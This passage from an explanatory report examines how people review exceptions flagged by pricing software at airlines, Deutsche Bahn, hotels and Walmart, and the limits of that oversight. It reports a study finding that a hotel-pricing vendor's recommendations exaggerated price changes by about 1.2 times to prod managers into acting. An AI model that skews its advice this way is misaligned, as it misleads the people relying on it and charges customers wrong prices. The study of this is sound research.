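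The airline later reorganised the work so that one group handled fares and customers' willingness to pay in each market, while the other handled the expected number of passengers and the offers on each flight. The second group could then correct part of the forecast itself, but still had to consult the first when the cause lay in customers' choices. The number of analysts stayed the same. Experts at the airline expected the new system to need fewer adjustments eventually. The researchers doubted this, but they had not counted the adjustments before or after. Their study is good evidence of what analysts at one airline could do and what they found difficult, but it does not show how often they intervened or how often they were right.

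### Comparing whole booking curves

Analysts at airlines and railways have traditionally picked out exceptions by looking through bookings and relying on experience, much as Taylor's assistant went through the reports. In *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management*, Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2019) proposed software to do the first part of this job. The software examines each departure's *booking curve*, the running total of tickets sold from the opening of sales to the day of travel.

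The method has five steps:

1. Collect the booking curves of comparable departures, such as the same train on different days.
2. If a departure is still on sale, extend its curve to the day of travel. The software uses only that departure's own bookings for this. Data from other departures would make the curve look more normal, and the purpose is to bring out differences rather than to predict sales accurately.
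3. Measure how typical each curve is. At any one time, the score is the smaller of two shares: the share of curves with that many bookings or fewer, and the share with more. If only 3 curves in 100 are as low as this one, it scores 0.03, while a curve in the middle scores about 0.5. A weighted average over the whole booking period gives the curve's *depth*.
4. Set the threshold. The software draws 1,000 new samples from the curves, favouring typical ones and adding a little random variation. In each sample it finds the depth that only 1 percent of curves fall below, and it takes the median of the 1,000 results.
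5. Flag every curve at or below the threshold, remove it, and repeat until no more curves qualify.

The method uses the whole booking curve, so it can detect a departure with an ordinary total number of bookings made at unusual times. It also has no fixed quota of flags, unlike a rule that flags the top and bottom 2.5 percent of departures, which would raise the same number of flags in a normal month and a chaotic one.

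Rennie and colleagues tested it in a simulation, where they knew which departures were unusual. Each departure had 200 seats, and on average 240 people wanted one, with a standard deviation of about 15.5. For a small share of departures, usually 5 percent, they raised or lowered this average. They scored each method by averaging its recall with the share of ordinary departures it left unflagged. A perfect method scores 1, and flagging at random scores 0.5.

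| Shift in demand | Customers gained or lost | In standard deviations | Score of the curve method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 3.9 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 12.5% | 30 | 1.9 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| 10% | 24 | 1.5 | Slightly lower |
| 5% | 12 | 0.8 | About 0.75 at best |
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.2 | Close to 0.5 |

For the two larger shifts, a test based on distance from the median, similar to the standard-deviation test that caught the 30-dollar toaster, scored only 0.50 to 0.54. It examined each point in time separately and flagged only very large deviations.

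The method detects shifts of 5 percent poorly and shifts of 1 percent hardly at all. The researchers did not regard a 1 percent shift as a real outlier, and on one departure it would cost little, but small errors can add up across many departures. If the forecast is 5 percent too low for every train, the method won't flag the error, because it compares the trains only with one another.

Even a method with a high score can raise many false alarms, because unusual departures are rare. A score of 0.93 could mean the method catches 90 percent of unusual departures and wrongly flags 4 percent of ordinary ones. If 5 percent of departures are unusual, only about 54 percent of those it flags would be unusual.

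Every method did badly at the start of the booking period, when there were few bookings to compare, and the researchers concluded that analysts have to rely on their own knowledge at that stage. Extending the unfinished curves helped most in the middle of the period. With the extension, the balance between correct flags and false alarms was best 16 steps before departure in a 30-step booking period, compared with 9 steps without it. Analysts would therefore receive a reliable warning while the airline or railway had more seats left to sell.

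### Demand that leaves no booking

Sales records show what customers bought, which may be less than they wanted to buy. Once a fare class reaches its booking limit, the system stops selling it, and customers who then leave without a ticket do not appear in the bookings.

On the example train, the limit for 120-dollar tickets is 58. Suppose 50 people normally want one. If a festival elsewhere reduces that number to 10, recorded bookings fall by the full 40. If a festival at the destination raises it to 90, bookings rise by only 8 before they reach the limit, although demand has risen by 40. Some of the people turned away may pay 300 dollars and appear in the bookings for the other class, but the rest take a bus or stay at home and don't appear in the train's bookings at all.

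This makes an unexpected rise in demand harder to detect than an equal fall, and Rennie and colleagues found that difference with all the simpler methods they tested. Their own method did about equally well in both directions, because a departure that attracts too many customers usually has an unusual booking curve before it reaches its limits, and the method can still use that part of the curve afterwards. It had trouble when a larger share of customers booked early and paid little, and its score dipped at about the time the limits closed the cheaper classes.

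Hidden demand can also distort later forecasts. Revenue management systems estimate how many tickets the airline or railway would have sold without the limits, a step called *unconstraining*. If the estimate for the festival weekend is too low, the railway's initial forecast for the next festival will also be too low. An analyst may not notice the error, because a train whose cheap tickets sold out early looks like a success.

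### The test on German trains

Rennie and colleagues also applied their method to 1,387 booking curves from Deutsche Bahn, Germany's main railway company. All came from one direct connection at a single departure time. Each curve had 18 readings, starting 91 days before travel. Before comparing the curves, they removed the usual differences between days of the week and allowed for winter timetable changes, which shorten the booking period.

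The method flagged 66 curves, or about 5 percent. Of these, 30 matched public holidays or other known events. The other 36 are more interesting, because analysts already know about public holidays. Deutsche Bahn's experts judged that the number of flags was suitable for their analysts and that most of the flagged departures would have benefited from a correction.

That supports the method's usefulness but does not establish its precision or recall. "Most" could be anything above half, and the 36 flags without a known event may include false alarms. Nobody had a full list of the departures with unusual demand, so the number the method missed is unknown. The experts also judged in hindsight, from completed curves, whereas an analyst has to act while the train is still on sale.

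### When a better forecast earns less

To estimate what detection could be worth, Rennie and colleagues simulated the revenue from correcting a wrong forecast. They compared two ways of setting booking limits. EMSRb ("expected marginal seat revenue") extends the calculation for the two-class train to more classes. EMSRb-MR also accounts for customers buying the cheapest ticket on offer even when they would have paid more. The table gives the average change in revenue when the system uses the correct forecast from the start.

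| Actual demand compared with forecast | EMSRb | EMSRb-MR |
|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | +7.5% | +6.9% |
| 12.5% lower | +3.6% | +4.4% |
| 12.5% higher | −2.5% | +3.3% |
| 25% higher | −4.2% | +7.4% |

With EMSRb, correcting a forecast that was too low reduced revenue. EMSRb tends to hold back too many seats for expensive tickets, and a low forecast partly offsets this because the system then holds back fewer. Correcting the forecast makes the system turn away more customers for cheap tickets, and seats stay empty. In the simulations where forecast demand was one and a half times the number of seats and actual demand was 25 percent higher than forecast, the correction reduced revenue by 6.8 percent.

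This is a problem for the fourth premise, that the corrected price is better than the machine's. The flag is right, and the analyst recognises the error and enters the true figure in time, but the company still earns less because the error was offsetting another one. Rennie and colleagues argue that an airline should not want a system that depends on one error to offset another. In the long run, the airline could fix the rule that sets the limits. An analyst handling tomorrow's flights can't do that, and may not know about the offsetting errors.

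With EMSRb-MR the corrections helped in every case, but these figures are close to an upper limit because they assume that someone knows the true demand before sales begin. In a further simulation, the software had to detect the unusual departures first. The gains were largest fairly early in the booking period, when there was enough data to flag a departure and still enough time to act. This simulation still assumed that analysts corrected every real outlier perfectly and made no changes after false alarms, which sets *r* and *c* to 100 percent in the model *f* × *r* × *t* × *c*.

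### Ranking the alerts

Deutsche Bahn's experts estimate that they can reasonably adjust less than 1 percent of forecasts. For this reason, Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues (2021) ranked the flags in *Outlier detection in network revenue management* rather than just listing them. In the first study, which covered a single connection, flagging 5 percent of departures produced at least five times as many cases as analysts could adjust at that rate.

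The new study also covered journeys over several *legs*, the stretches between one stop and the next. Deutsche Bahn's long-distance network has more than 1,000 stations and over 110,000 direct combinations of origin and destination. In November 2019, only 7 percent of its passengers booked a single leg, and almost half booked five or more. If a concert fills a train from one end of the line to the other, each leg gains some passengers, but the increase on any one leg may be hard to detect among the other bookings.

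The software therefore first groups neighbouring legs whose bookings rise and fall together. For each departure it then calculates how far the depth *d* of the curve on each leg is below that leg's threshold *C*:

*z* = (*C* − *d*) / *C*

The method scores each leg by how far its depth falls below the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold, then adds up the positive scores and ranks departures by the total. If the threshold is 0.10 on all four legs of a route, a train with depths of 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12 gets 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.4, since the last leg is above the threshold and adds nothing. A train with a depth of 0.02 on one leg and ordinary booking curves on the others gets 0.8, so it ranks lower even though its worst leg is more extreme.

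The software converts the totals to a severity between 0 and 1. A severity of 0.9 means that the total is higher than about 90 percent of the totals in the researchers' statistical model of flagged departures. It should not be read as a 90 percent chance that demand is unusual.

This ranking leaves out money, unlike a ranking by expected preventable loss. Severity reflects how unusual the bookings are and how many legs they affect, so a nearly empty regional stretch with cheap fares can rank above a busy and expensive one. Rennie and colleagues suggest that a company could add the average fare or the revenue at risk.

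In simulations with 5 unusual departures among 500, the departure at the top of the list was almost always one of the unusual ones. The method needed about 30 flags to reach the same recall that an alternative method reached with about 250. Ranking improved precision most on short lists, which matters for a company that can adjust only 1 percent of its forecasts. However, real outliers further down the ranking are left off a short list and get no review. The smallest change in demand that the method could detect in the network was about 10 percent, a size it had found fairly easily on a single leg.

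On real bookings from a four-leg stretch, the software flagged 40 departures, or 11 percent. At Deutsche Bahn's estimated capacity, analysts would have time to review only about the top three. Of the 40 flags, 23 matched known holidays or events, as did 70 percent of the top ten. The analysts would therefore spend most of their time on departures they could have found on a calendar. Those may still need a correction, since a calendar does not show how many people will travel. But the unexpected cases, which are the main reason to use the software, are more common further down the list, where analysts would not have time to look.

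Once analysts have picked a departure, they have to decide how widely to correct. High bookings on two neighbouring legs could come from people travelling over both, or from people on a much longer trip. Rennie and colleagues simulated three strategies on a route with four legs:

- A cautious correction changes the forecasts only for trips of one leg, on the legs affected.
- A broad correction changes the forecast for every trip that includes an affected leg.
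- A middle course changes the one-leg trips and the trip along the whole route, which is usually the most popular.

When the extra or missing passengers were travelling the whole route, all three strategies earned more than doing nothing, and the middle course achieved 87 percent of the gain from a perfect correction. When the change affected only a one-leg trip, the broad correction earned less than no correction because it made the forecasts worse for legs where demand was normal. The flag was right in both situations, but the analyst also needed to know where the passengers were going, which bookings recorded leg by leg do not show.

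### What airlines say about overseeing AI pricing

The methods above assume that people set the fares and software chooses among them. Some airlines are now testing software that recommends the fares as well. This could remove a safeguard, since a system restricted to a list of approved fares can pick the wrong one but can't produce a fare of 4 dollars. An airline that gives up the list needs hard limits on fares to prevent such errors.

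Delta Air Lines has been using software from the Israeli company Fetcherr and has described it differently to different audiences. At an investor event in November 2024, Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, called the AI a "super analyst" that works continuously. The travel blogger Gary Leff recounts the event in *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs* (Leff, 2026). He writes that Delta wanted to combine setting fares and deciding which to offer into one job that produces a price for each request. It had begun by letting the system control a small share of its domestic seats under tight constraints. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters that Delta planned to use the technology on 20 percent of its domestic network by the end of 2025.

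Axios' *Senators raise alarm over Delta's AI pricing plan* (2025) reports that three US senators wrote to Delta in July 2025. They feared the airline would set fares at each person's "pain point", and objected that customers could not know what data the companies would collect or how they would train the algorithm. Delta (2025) replied that it neither used nor planned to use personal data to set individual prices. It called the software "a decision-support tool" and said its analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations" to keep them in line with the company's strategy. It also said the tool would reduce manual work and let analysts concentrate on "high-priority tasks".

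Most of the public argument has been about personal data rather than review. Robert Isom, the chief executive of American Airlines, called Delta's use of AI "not appropriate" and said that American did not plan to use AI to price its fares, according to The Points Guy, a travel site. The longer quotation in Travel Weekly's *Delta responds to AI pricing controversy* shows that he was objecting to "tricking" customers. In these remarks, Isom did not say how closely American's analysts check its existing systems. The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said in August 2025 that the department would investigate any airline that used AI to set individual fares, as PYMNTS reported. That December, Sachs (2026) reported in *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI* on a class action alleging that Delta does this. The allegation contradicts what Delta told the senators.

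Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, discussed the subject again on a podcast in August 2026. In the passages Leff quotes, Bastian said that "trust and governance" were very important and that he preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because the technology would make Delta's people "smarter and better". Leff takes this to mean that Delta will remove people from some decisions. Bastian does not say so in those passages, but he does not describe any particular check either.

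According to Delta's letter, the company was testing Fetcherr's recommendations in both domestic and international markets in mid-2025, and it had tens of millions of fares on sale at any time. The letter gives no information on how many recommendations the software makes, how many of them analysts open, what sends one to an analyst, or how often analysts change them. The 2020 field study could list the controls that analysts used because the researchers had worked inside the airline, but the public evidence on Delta's oversight consists of the company's own descriptions.

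With so many fares, "oversee" is unlikely to mean reading each recommendation. Reviewing changes to 1 percent of 10 million fares a day, at 30 seconds each, would occupy more than 100 analysts. Delta could group the recommendations by route, review only the exceptions, or check overall results, any of which would fit the wording of its letter.

Analysts therefore control prices only if recommendations that nobody opens lapse. If those recommendations take effect instead, the software sets the prices and analysts can correct only what they notice. In November 2025 a group of US House members asked Delta whether it accepts Fetcherr's recommendations by default and whether it has automated this step for any part of its pricing. Delta did not answer either question in its July letter.

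## Hotels: the exception is a date that needs attention

A hotel with 100 rooms in six types that takes bookings a year ahead has 2,190 prices at any moment, one for each room type on each night. Demand often rises or falls for every room type on the same night, as when there is a concert or a snowstorm, so it makes sense for a manager to review the 365 dates rather than the 2,190 individual prices.

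### The daily routine

The revenue management system recalculates prices as bookings, cancellations and competitors' rates come in. In *Can AI-based pricing lift hotel revenue?*, a podcast from the hotel software company Mews, Conor Winders says the company's system monitors the market and the hotel's own data "all day, every day" to predict the best price.

Whether a person has to approve a new price depends on the hotel's settings. In *The ultimate buyer's guide to revenue management systems*, another vendor, Duetto, describes recommendations that a manager accepts by pressing a button, and says that the strongest systems let managers choose between full control and more automation. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) mentions an intermediate arrangement, offered by some pricing companies, in which the software automatically publishes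 new prices within a set range and a person has to approve any outside it.

Under exception review, most prices go live this way, and the manager starts the day with a short list of dates. Voltchkoff (2025), in *The Hotel Revenue Playbook*, an article for the software company LodgIQ, recommends opening revenue meetings with the previous day's exceptions. A hotel might use alerts like these:

| Alert for a date | What may be behind it |
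|---|---|
| Bookings far ahead of the usual pace | An event, a group booking, or a price that is too low |
| Bookings far behind the usual pace | A price that is too high, or a fault that has taken the hotel off a booking site |
| Only a few rooms left, weeks before arrival | Strong demand, or prices that stayed low for too long |
| A large move in competitors' prices | News that the rivals heard first, or a misread rate |

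Suppose the 100-room hotel sets an alert for any date that gains more than 10 bookings in 24 hours. One Tuesday in March, the alert appears for a Saturday in June. The hotel had already sold 40 rooms for that night and has sold 12 more since Monday, all at $120.

The manager has to open the bookings to find out why. If all 12 rooms are for one wedding party, demand from other guests hasn't changed and the price may be right. If 12 separate guests booked after a band announced a concert, the other 48 rooms are probably too cheap. If a booking site is listing the room at 12 dollars by mistake, the manager has to correct that price at once.

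In the concert example, if the right price is 180 dollars and the hotel will fill up, it has already lost 720 dollars (12 rooms sold at 60 dollars too little) but can still avoid losing 2,880 dollars on the other 48. In the model *f* × *r* × *t* × *c*, *t* is therefore 80 percent. If the manager doesn't look until Friday and the hotel sells 30 more rooms by then, *t* falls to 30 percent. A system that publishes its own prices may have raised the rate after the first few bookings, in which case the manager only has to judge whether the increase was large enough.

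The alert would be less useful close to arrival. If the hotel normally sells one room a day for a date three months away, it will almost never sell more than 10 in a day by chance. If it normally sells eight a day in the last week, and guests book independently, chance alone will set off the alert on about 18 percent of days. The alert also misses a date for which the hotel sells three rooms a day for ten days instead of the usual one. To catch that, the system has to compare total bookings so far with the usual total the same number of days before arrival, as the booking-curve method does for trains.

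In *From Operator to Architect*, Sherri Kimes (2026), a professor emerita at Cornell University, recommends a different kind of check, in which managers spend 15 minutes a week reviewing the system's key decisions and asking whether they make strategic sense. At 30 seconds each, that is enough for 30 decisions. If each of the hotel's 2,190 prices changes once a week, the manager sees about 1.4 percent of the changes, so the value of the check depends on how those 30 are chosen. Kimes also expects managers to supply information the system lacks, such as news of a street festival or a competitor's rumoured sale.

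Vendors' claims about the benefits of their systems are marketing. Mews' *What does AI-ready actually mean for your hotel in 2026?* (2026) reports an average gain of 13.7 percent in revenue per square metre over hotels that had not been using a revenue management system, and 20 to 30 hours of staff time saved each month. The article doesn't explain how Mews made the comparison. Even if the figures are right, they concern the benefits of having a system rather than how a manager should supervise it.

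### Minimum and maximum rates

The *minimum rate* and *maximum rate* are the lowest and highest prices the system can charge for a room. Suppose they are 90 and 250 dollars for a double room.

These limits stop gross errors, but they can also hide a problem. Suppose a trade fair is coming, and the system calculates a price of 260 dollars, then 290, then 320. The maximum is 250, so the hotel publishes 250 every day for five weeks. A test for large changes finds nothing because the published price hasn't moved, and a test for prices above the maximum finds nothing either. But if the hotel could have sold 40 rooms at 320 dollars, the limit costs it 2,800 dollars a night.

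A price at the minimum is harder to judge. Suppose the system would charge 70 dollars on a quiet night in February, but the minimum is 90, and each occupied room costs the hotel 30 dollars in cleaning, breakfast and commission. If the hotel sells 30 rooms at 90 dollars, it earns 1,800 dollars after those costs. At 70 dollars it earns only 40 per room, so it needs to sell more than 45 rooms to do better. If it would sell only 40, the minimum earns more and the manager should keep it.

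The limit may also be holding down a price that is based on an error. If the system has misread a rival's rate as 900 dollars, it may raise its own price to the maximum and keep it there. Raising the maximum would then make the pricing error worse.

To find these cases, the hotel needs a record of the price the system would have charged without the limits. It can then flag any date whose price has stayed at a limit for, say, two weeks, and rank the flagged dates by the gap between the two prices times the number of unsold rooms. The trade fair, with a gap of 70 dollars and 40 unsold rooms, scores 2,800. A date with a gap of 5 dollars and 10 unsold rooms scores 50 and can wait. The score is only a rough guide, because a hotel that never charges more than 250 dollars has no booking data on what guests would pay above that.

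If prices outside the range need a manager's approval, the hotel also has to decide what to charge until the manager acts. Suppose the old price was 180 dollars and the system now recommends 320. If the hotel keeps the old price in the meantime, it can lose 140 dollars on each room it sells. If it charges the 250-dollar maximum instead, it loses at most 70.

### What happened when managers had to approve every price

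In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied (*Management Science*, January 2026), the old price stayed until the manager changed it. This was true of every price, not just unusual ones.

The data came from a European company that recommends prices to hundreds of independent hotels. The dataset covered nine of these hotels, eight in resorts and one in a city, for about 14 months each. It had about 60,000 bookings and almost 6 million daily observations, each with the recommended price and the actual price of a room type on a future date. The hotels were family-run and had about 50 rooms each, and their managers spent only a small part of the week on prices. A manager could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but had to open another screen to type in a different price.

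Recommendations changed about once every 7 days, and actual prices about once every 35. For their main analysis, Garcia and colleagues used the one-third of observations in which the price had matched the recommendation after the last change. The chance of a price change on any given day was below 1 percent if the recommendation had not moved since then, and just over 11 percent if it had moved by more than 10 percent. At the higher rate, the price would take about nine days on average to change after a large move in the recommendation.

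When managers did act, they copied the recommendation exactly in about 84 percent of cases, and in 95 percent of cases when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent. When they typed in their own price, they changed the price by about 0.72 percent for every 1 percent that the recommendation had moved.

Garcia and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which looking at a price takes effort. The manager can leave the old price alone at no cost, pay some attention and copy the recommendation, or think harder and set a different price. A wrong price costs the hotel an amount proportional to

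(*p* − *p**)²

where *p* is the actual price and *p** is the best one. Both the manager and the software company want to reduce this loss, but only the manager bears the effort. The company would therefore like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile, and it can encourage this by exaggerating.

Suppose a room costs 100 dollars and the algorithm's information supports a price of 110. If the system recommends 112 instead, leaving the price at 100 looks more costly, so the manager is more likely to change it. But a manager who copies the recommendation charges 2 dollars too much. In the model, managers know the advice is exaggerated and allow for it when they think a price through. The company still can't gain by switching to honest advice while managers expect exaggeration, because they would discount the honest advice too and act less often.

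The researchers estimate that recommendations exaggerated the necessary change by a factor of 1.2 across all nine hotels. Their estimates for the individual hotels imply factors from about 1.1 to 1.7, although the paper's introduction gives a range of 1.05 to 1.5. They inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded, because they had no access to the algorithm and could not know the best price for any room, so the estimate depends on their model. The gap between 0.72 and 1 would suggest a factor of 1.39 on its own, but in the model, part of that gap arises because managers set their own price mostly when they know something that contradicts the recommendation.

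They then used the model to estimate what would happen if the algorithm set every price. The table shows how much of the loss from wrong prices each arrangement would remove in five of the hotels, compared with never changing a price. These figures leave out the cost of the managers' effort.

| Hotel | Manager approves every change | Algorithm sets every price |
|---|---|---|
| A (resort) | 0.9% | 3.9% |
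| I (city) | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| B (resort) | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| E (resort) | 3.0% | 23.9% |
| G (resort) | 3.2% | 35.7% |

Across all nine hotels, full automation would remove between 4 and 36 percent of the loss from wrong prices. About 80 percent of the gain comes from changing prices more often, 10 percent from ending the exaggeration, and 10 percent from saving the managers' effort. The 4 to 36 percent range is not an increase in revenue, and the study does not give the loss in euros.

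Automation does better here even though the managers know more than the algorithm. In the estimates for hotel A, the algorithm's information explains only about 4 percent of the variation in the best price, and the manager could discover the rest. But using that knowledge takes so much effort that the manager seldom does it. The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary of the study, attributes this to the large number of recommendations. In the model, automation would do worse at a hotel whose manager knows enough and can change prices with little effort, which might be true of a large hotel with a full-time revenue manager.

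The study is strong evidence against making a busy manager approve every price when the old price stays in force by default. Even a manager with good judgement prevents little loss if most prices wait weeks for approval. In that case the third premise, that the correction comes in time, is false.

The study did not test exception review. Letting the software publish ordinary changes would probably capture part of the gain from more frequent pricing, but the largest changes would still wait for a person, and a long wait for those loses the most money. Managers with only a few cases to approve may or may not handle them much faster than the managers in the study did. The comparison also assumes that the algorithm's information is sound. The model leaves out errors such as misplaced decimal points and misread competitor rates, so it can't show how much a hotel would lose if nobody checked for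 them.

### How many hotels let software publish prices

No good figure exists for the share of hotels that publish prices without approval. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 instead cover whether respondents own a system, use AI, or feel comfortable with it.

The best evidence on small hotels comes from a survey of about 1,500 hotels in six European countries, with a median size of 31 rooms. According to HES-SO Valais-Wallis' *European Hospitality*, 40 percent had a formal revenue management strategy, and 44 percent of those used a dedicated revenue management system. That is about 18 percent of all the hotels, not counting any that had a system but no formal strategy. *Artificial Intelligence in European Hotels* (Schegg, 2025) reports from the same survey that 41 percent used AI and that 42 percent of these had dynamic pricing tools, or about 17 percent overall. Some of those hotels will require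 a manager to approve prices, so the share that publishes them automatically is probably lower. A 2020 estimate put the share of hotels with automated systems below 20 percent, but it used a different sample and different questions, so comparing the figures would not give a reliable trend.

Hotel chains use more software. In h2c's *AI & Automation in Hospitality* (2025), a survey of 171 chains, 40 percent used AI in revenue management. That figure doesn't measure automatic publishing either, because it can include chains whose software only recommends prices. Respondents rated their comfort with AI-driven pricing at 6.4 out of 10, and 44 percent expected revenue management to be among the functions most likely to become fully automatic within five years.

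Many hotels still change their prices rarely or by hand. These figures come from companies that sell hotel software and have an interest in showing that manual pricing is common:

- In SiteMinder's *Global hotel industry eyes billions in potential revenue through deepened system connectivity*, a survey of 700 hoteliers, 36 percent updated prices once a month or less.
- In SiteMinder's *Only 16% of small hotels focus on attracting new guests*, 29 percent of small hotels never changed their prices or did so once a year.
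- In TakeUp's *2025 Voice of Independent Hospitality Report* (2025), which covers nearly 200 independent operators, 51 percent adjusted prices manually.

The hotels studied by Garcia and colleagues had pricing software but still changed each price only about once every five weeks, so buying a system does not by itself move a hotel out of this group.

Where hotels do have revenue management systems, people often override them. Breffni Noone and Sherri Kimes surveyed 194 hoteliers, owners, asset managers, vendors and consultants, and 54 percent said they regularly overrode their system (McGoldrick, *Optimized to Fail*). The figure is a share of respondents, not hotels, and it doesn't distinguish managers who correct a few flagged dates from those who change prices every morning.

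Hotel owners are also divided over unsupervised AI. In a survey covered in AltexSoft's *Wyndham Report Shows 98% Hoteliers Use AI but Scared to Scale*, 40 percent were comfortable with AI operating without human oversight and 57 percent wanted supervision. The question was about AI in general, and owners may feel differently about prices. In Mews' 2026 survey, hoteliers put rate management among the tasks they were most comfortable automating further.

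## Online retail: the exception is a suspicious price

An online shop can compare a product's price with its cost, its past prices and rivals' prices, so its reviewers mostly look at individual prices rather than at dates or departures. The best-documented case is the system Walmart used for its own online prices in 2019. Ramakrishnan and Li published its formulas and reported the results of its launch, some of them disappointing. Walmart has probably changed the system since then.

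### How Walmart looked for errors

Walmart used two detectors. It started with the combined error score because this needed no examples of past errors. The score adds up how unusual a product's main price figures are relative to its cost, using separate averages for each of 160 departments.

Once reviewers had confirmed enough errors, Walmart added a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees to predict whether a price is wrong. It was trained on past errors and used 121 facts about each product, including its stock, the price change from the previous day, the number of units in a pack and any current promotion. The promotion data could help the model accept the clearance toaster's price of 26 dollars, which most of the simpler tests flagged.

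Ramakrishnan and Li tested several detectors on 1,068,000 prices, of which 1,068 were wrong, and measured the detectors' speed separately. The table includes *gradient boosting*, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the mistakes of the earlier ones.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time to check one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined error score | 29% | 23% | 0.09 milliseconds |
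| Gradient boosting | 93% | 96% | 0.17 milliseconds |
| Random forest | 94% | 94% | 216 milliseconds |

The high figures probably overstate how well the tree models perform. Staff had noticed about two thirds of the known errors over the years, and the rest came from reviews of earlier flags. The test could not include errors that nobody had noticed, so 94 percent is the share of discovered errors that the random forest caught. The researchers also removed products with extreme prices or costs from the set of correct prices. Unusual but correct prices cause many false alarms, so precision was likely to be lower in live use.

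Each flag came with a list of suspected causes. For the toaster priced at 4 dollars because a clerk mistyped its cost as 2.50, several figures look wrong, so the software lists the cost, which is part of every comparison. It then adds any figure that looks normal next to the suspect cost, in this case the 4-dollar price. Without the list, a reviewer might correct only the price, and the repricer could calculate the same wrong price again from the uncorrected cost.

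### Which flags reached a person

Once a day, the software checked the current price of every product in the catalogue. It sent the most serious cases to a review team that could handle a fixed number a day. The team passed them to specialists in each product category, who corrected the errors. A price that went wrong just after the daily check could stay live for almost 24 hours before the next check.

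To rank the cases, the software estimated the potential loss as the larger of two amounts:

profit loss = max(*xᵢ* − *price*) × *stock*

forgone revenue = min(*xᵢ*) × *stock*

Here *xᵢ* stands for the product's main price figures, such as its cost, its average past price and a competitor's price. The profit-loss formula, for prices that are too low, takes the largest gap between the current price and any other figure and assumes that the whole stock sells at the wrong price. The forgone-revenue formula, for prices that are too high, assumes that nothing sells and values the stock at the lowest figure, which can be the current price.

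The table applies both formulas to some invented errors. The only figures available are the current price, the cost and the past price, and the past price is the correct one.

| Product | Cost | Past price | Current price | Stock | Profit loss | Forgone revenue | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | $25 | $40 | $4 | 500 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 |
| Toaster | $25 | $40 | $30 | 500 | $5,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
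| Toaster | $25 | $40 | $400 | 500 | None | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Phone case | $2 | $8 | $0.80 | 200 | $1,440 | $160 | $1,440 |
| Last toaster in stock | $25 | $40 | $4 | 1 | $36 | $4 | $36 |

Like the 500 toasters in the top row, the phone cases and the last toaster are priced 90 percent too low. But if the review team only has time for errors that could lose the shop 5,000 dollars or more, nobody will check either price. The shop would need about 700 phone cases in stock before someone reviewed theirs. Skipping the last toaster is reasonable, because a review could save at most 36 dollars. Skipping the phone cases leaves the shop less protected, because a review that costs a few dollars could save up to 1,440.

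The formulas also overstate some errors. The 30-dollar toasters can cost the shop at most 5,000 dollars, but the software estimates the loss at 12,500 because it calculates forgone revenue even when the price is too low. It would estimate the same loss if the toasters were correctly priced and flagged by mistake. Large stocks of expensive goods therefore rank high however small the error is.

Another weakness is that the formulas use the size of the stock and ignore how fast it sells. The estimated loss on 500 toasters is the same whether the shop sells two a day or all of them in an afternoon. At two a day, a correction after a week still prevents 97 percent of the potential loss, but if they all sell in an afternoon, a correction the next morning prevents none of it.

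The system grouped cases by which detectors had flagged them, then sorted each group by estimated loss. Cases that both detectors had flagged came first, followed by those that only the random forest had flagged, and then those that only the error score had flagged. A 6,000-dollar case that both detectors flagged would therefore come before a 60,000-dollar case that only one did. If the chance of a real error were 90 percent for the first case and 40 percent for the second, the expected losses would be 5,400 and 24,000 dollars, and reviewers would start with the case with the smaller expected loss.

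### Blocking a price before customers see it

A daily check is too slow for the most expensive errors. Walmart also checked new prices as they came in, before they reached the website. If a price looked wrong and the estimated loss was high, the software kept the old price and alerted a specialist, who could correct the data or enter a price by hand.

This live check used only the combined error score, the weakest detector in the test. The software had to reach a decision in well under a millisecond, and the random forest took 216 milliseconds per price. At that rate, a single machine would have needed 60 hours to check 1 million updates one at a time. When the random forest processed many prices together, it took about 0.3 milliseconds each, so it was suitable for the daily check.

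The time limit does not fully explain the choice of the error score, because gradient boosting took only 0.17 milliseconds and caught far more errors in the test. Ramakrishnan and Li call speed "one primary reason" for the choice, and were still exploring better models for the live check.

Cost could be a similar obstacle for newer methods, such as the language-model agent that Sartipi and colleagues built at Amazon to check for high prices. If each check cost 10 cents, for example, checking 1 million updates a day would cost $100,000 daily.

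Walmart also chose a strict threshold for the error score, to build trust in the new system. It picked the value that maximised

*F*₀.₁ = 1.01 × *P* × *R* / (0.01 × *P* + *R*)

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. This measure gives precision far more weight. A detector with 90 percent precision and 10 percent recall scores 0.83, while one with 50 percent precision and 90 percent recall scores only 0.50. The 23 percent recall in the test came from a threshold that gave precision and recall equal weight, so the stricter live version probably caught even fewer errors.

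A 2022 patent application, which shares its title and many formulas with the paper by Ramakrishnan and Li, describes blocking an update when the estimated loss exceeds a threshold. The design can block changes to costs as well as prices, which would stop a mistyped cost before the repricer used it. The application is not evidence that Walmart uses every feature it describes.

Blocking largely prevents late corrections, because customers never see the wrong price. But it makes false alarms more expensive. Suppose a supplier doubles the toaster's cost to 50 dollars, and the repricer raises the price from 40 to 80. If the software blocks the increase, the shop keeps selling at 40 dollars and loses 10 on each toaster. If the review came after publication, the new price would be live while the reviewer checked it.

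### What happened in the first two months

Detailed results exist only for the daily check. It raised 5,205 alerts in two months, and 1,625 of them had a verdict when Ramakrishnan and Li analysed the data. Reviewers had marked 756 of these as false alarms. (The paper's text also gives the number as 836, but only 756 fits the reported precision.)

| Result | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|
| 31% of alerts had a verdict | The correction comes in time |
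| A review typically took one to two weeks | The correction comes in time |
| Precision was 53.5% | The flags contain most of the potential loss, but only indirectly, because false alarms take up reviewers' time |
| In a recheck of 100 "false alarms", about 49% were real problems | The reviewer can tell right from wrong |

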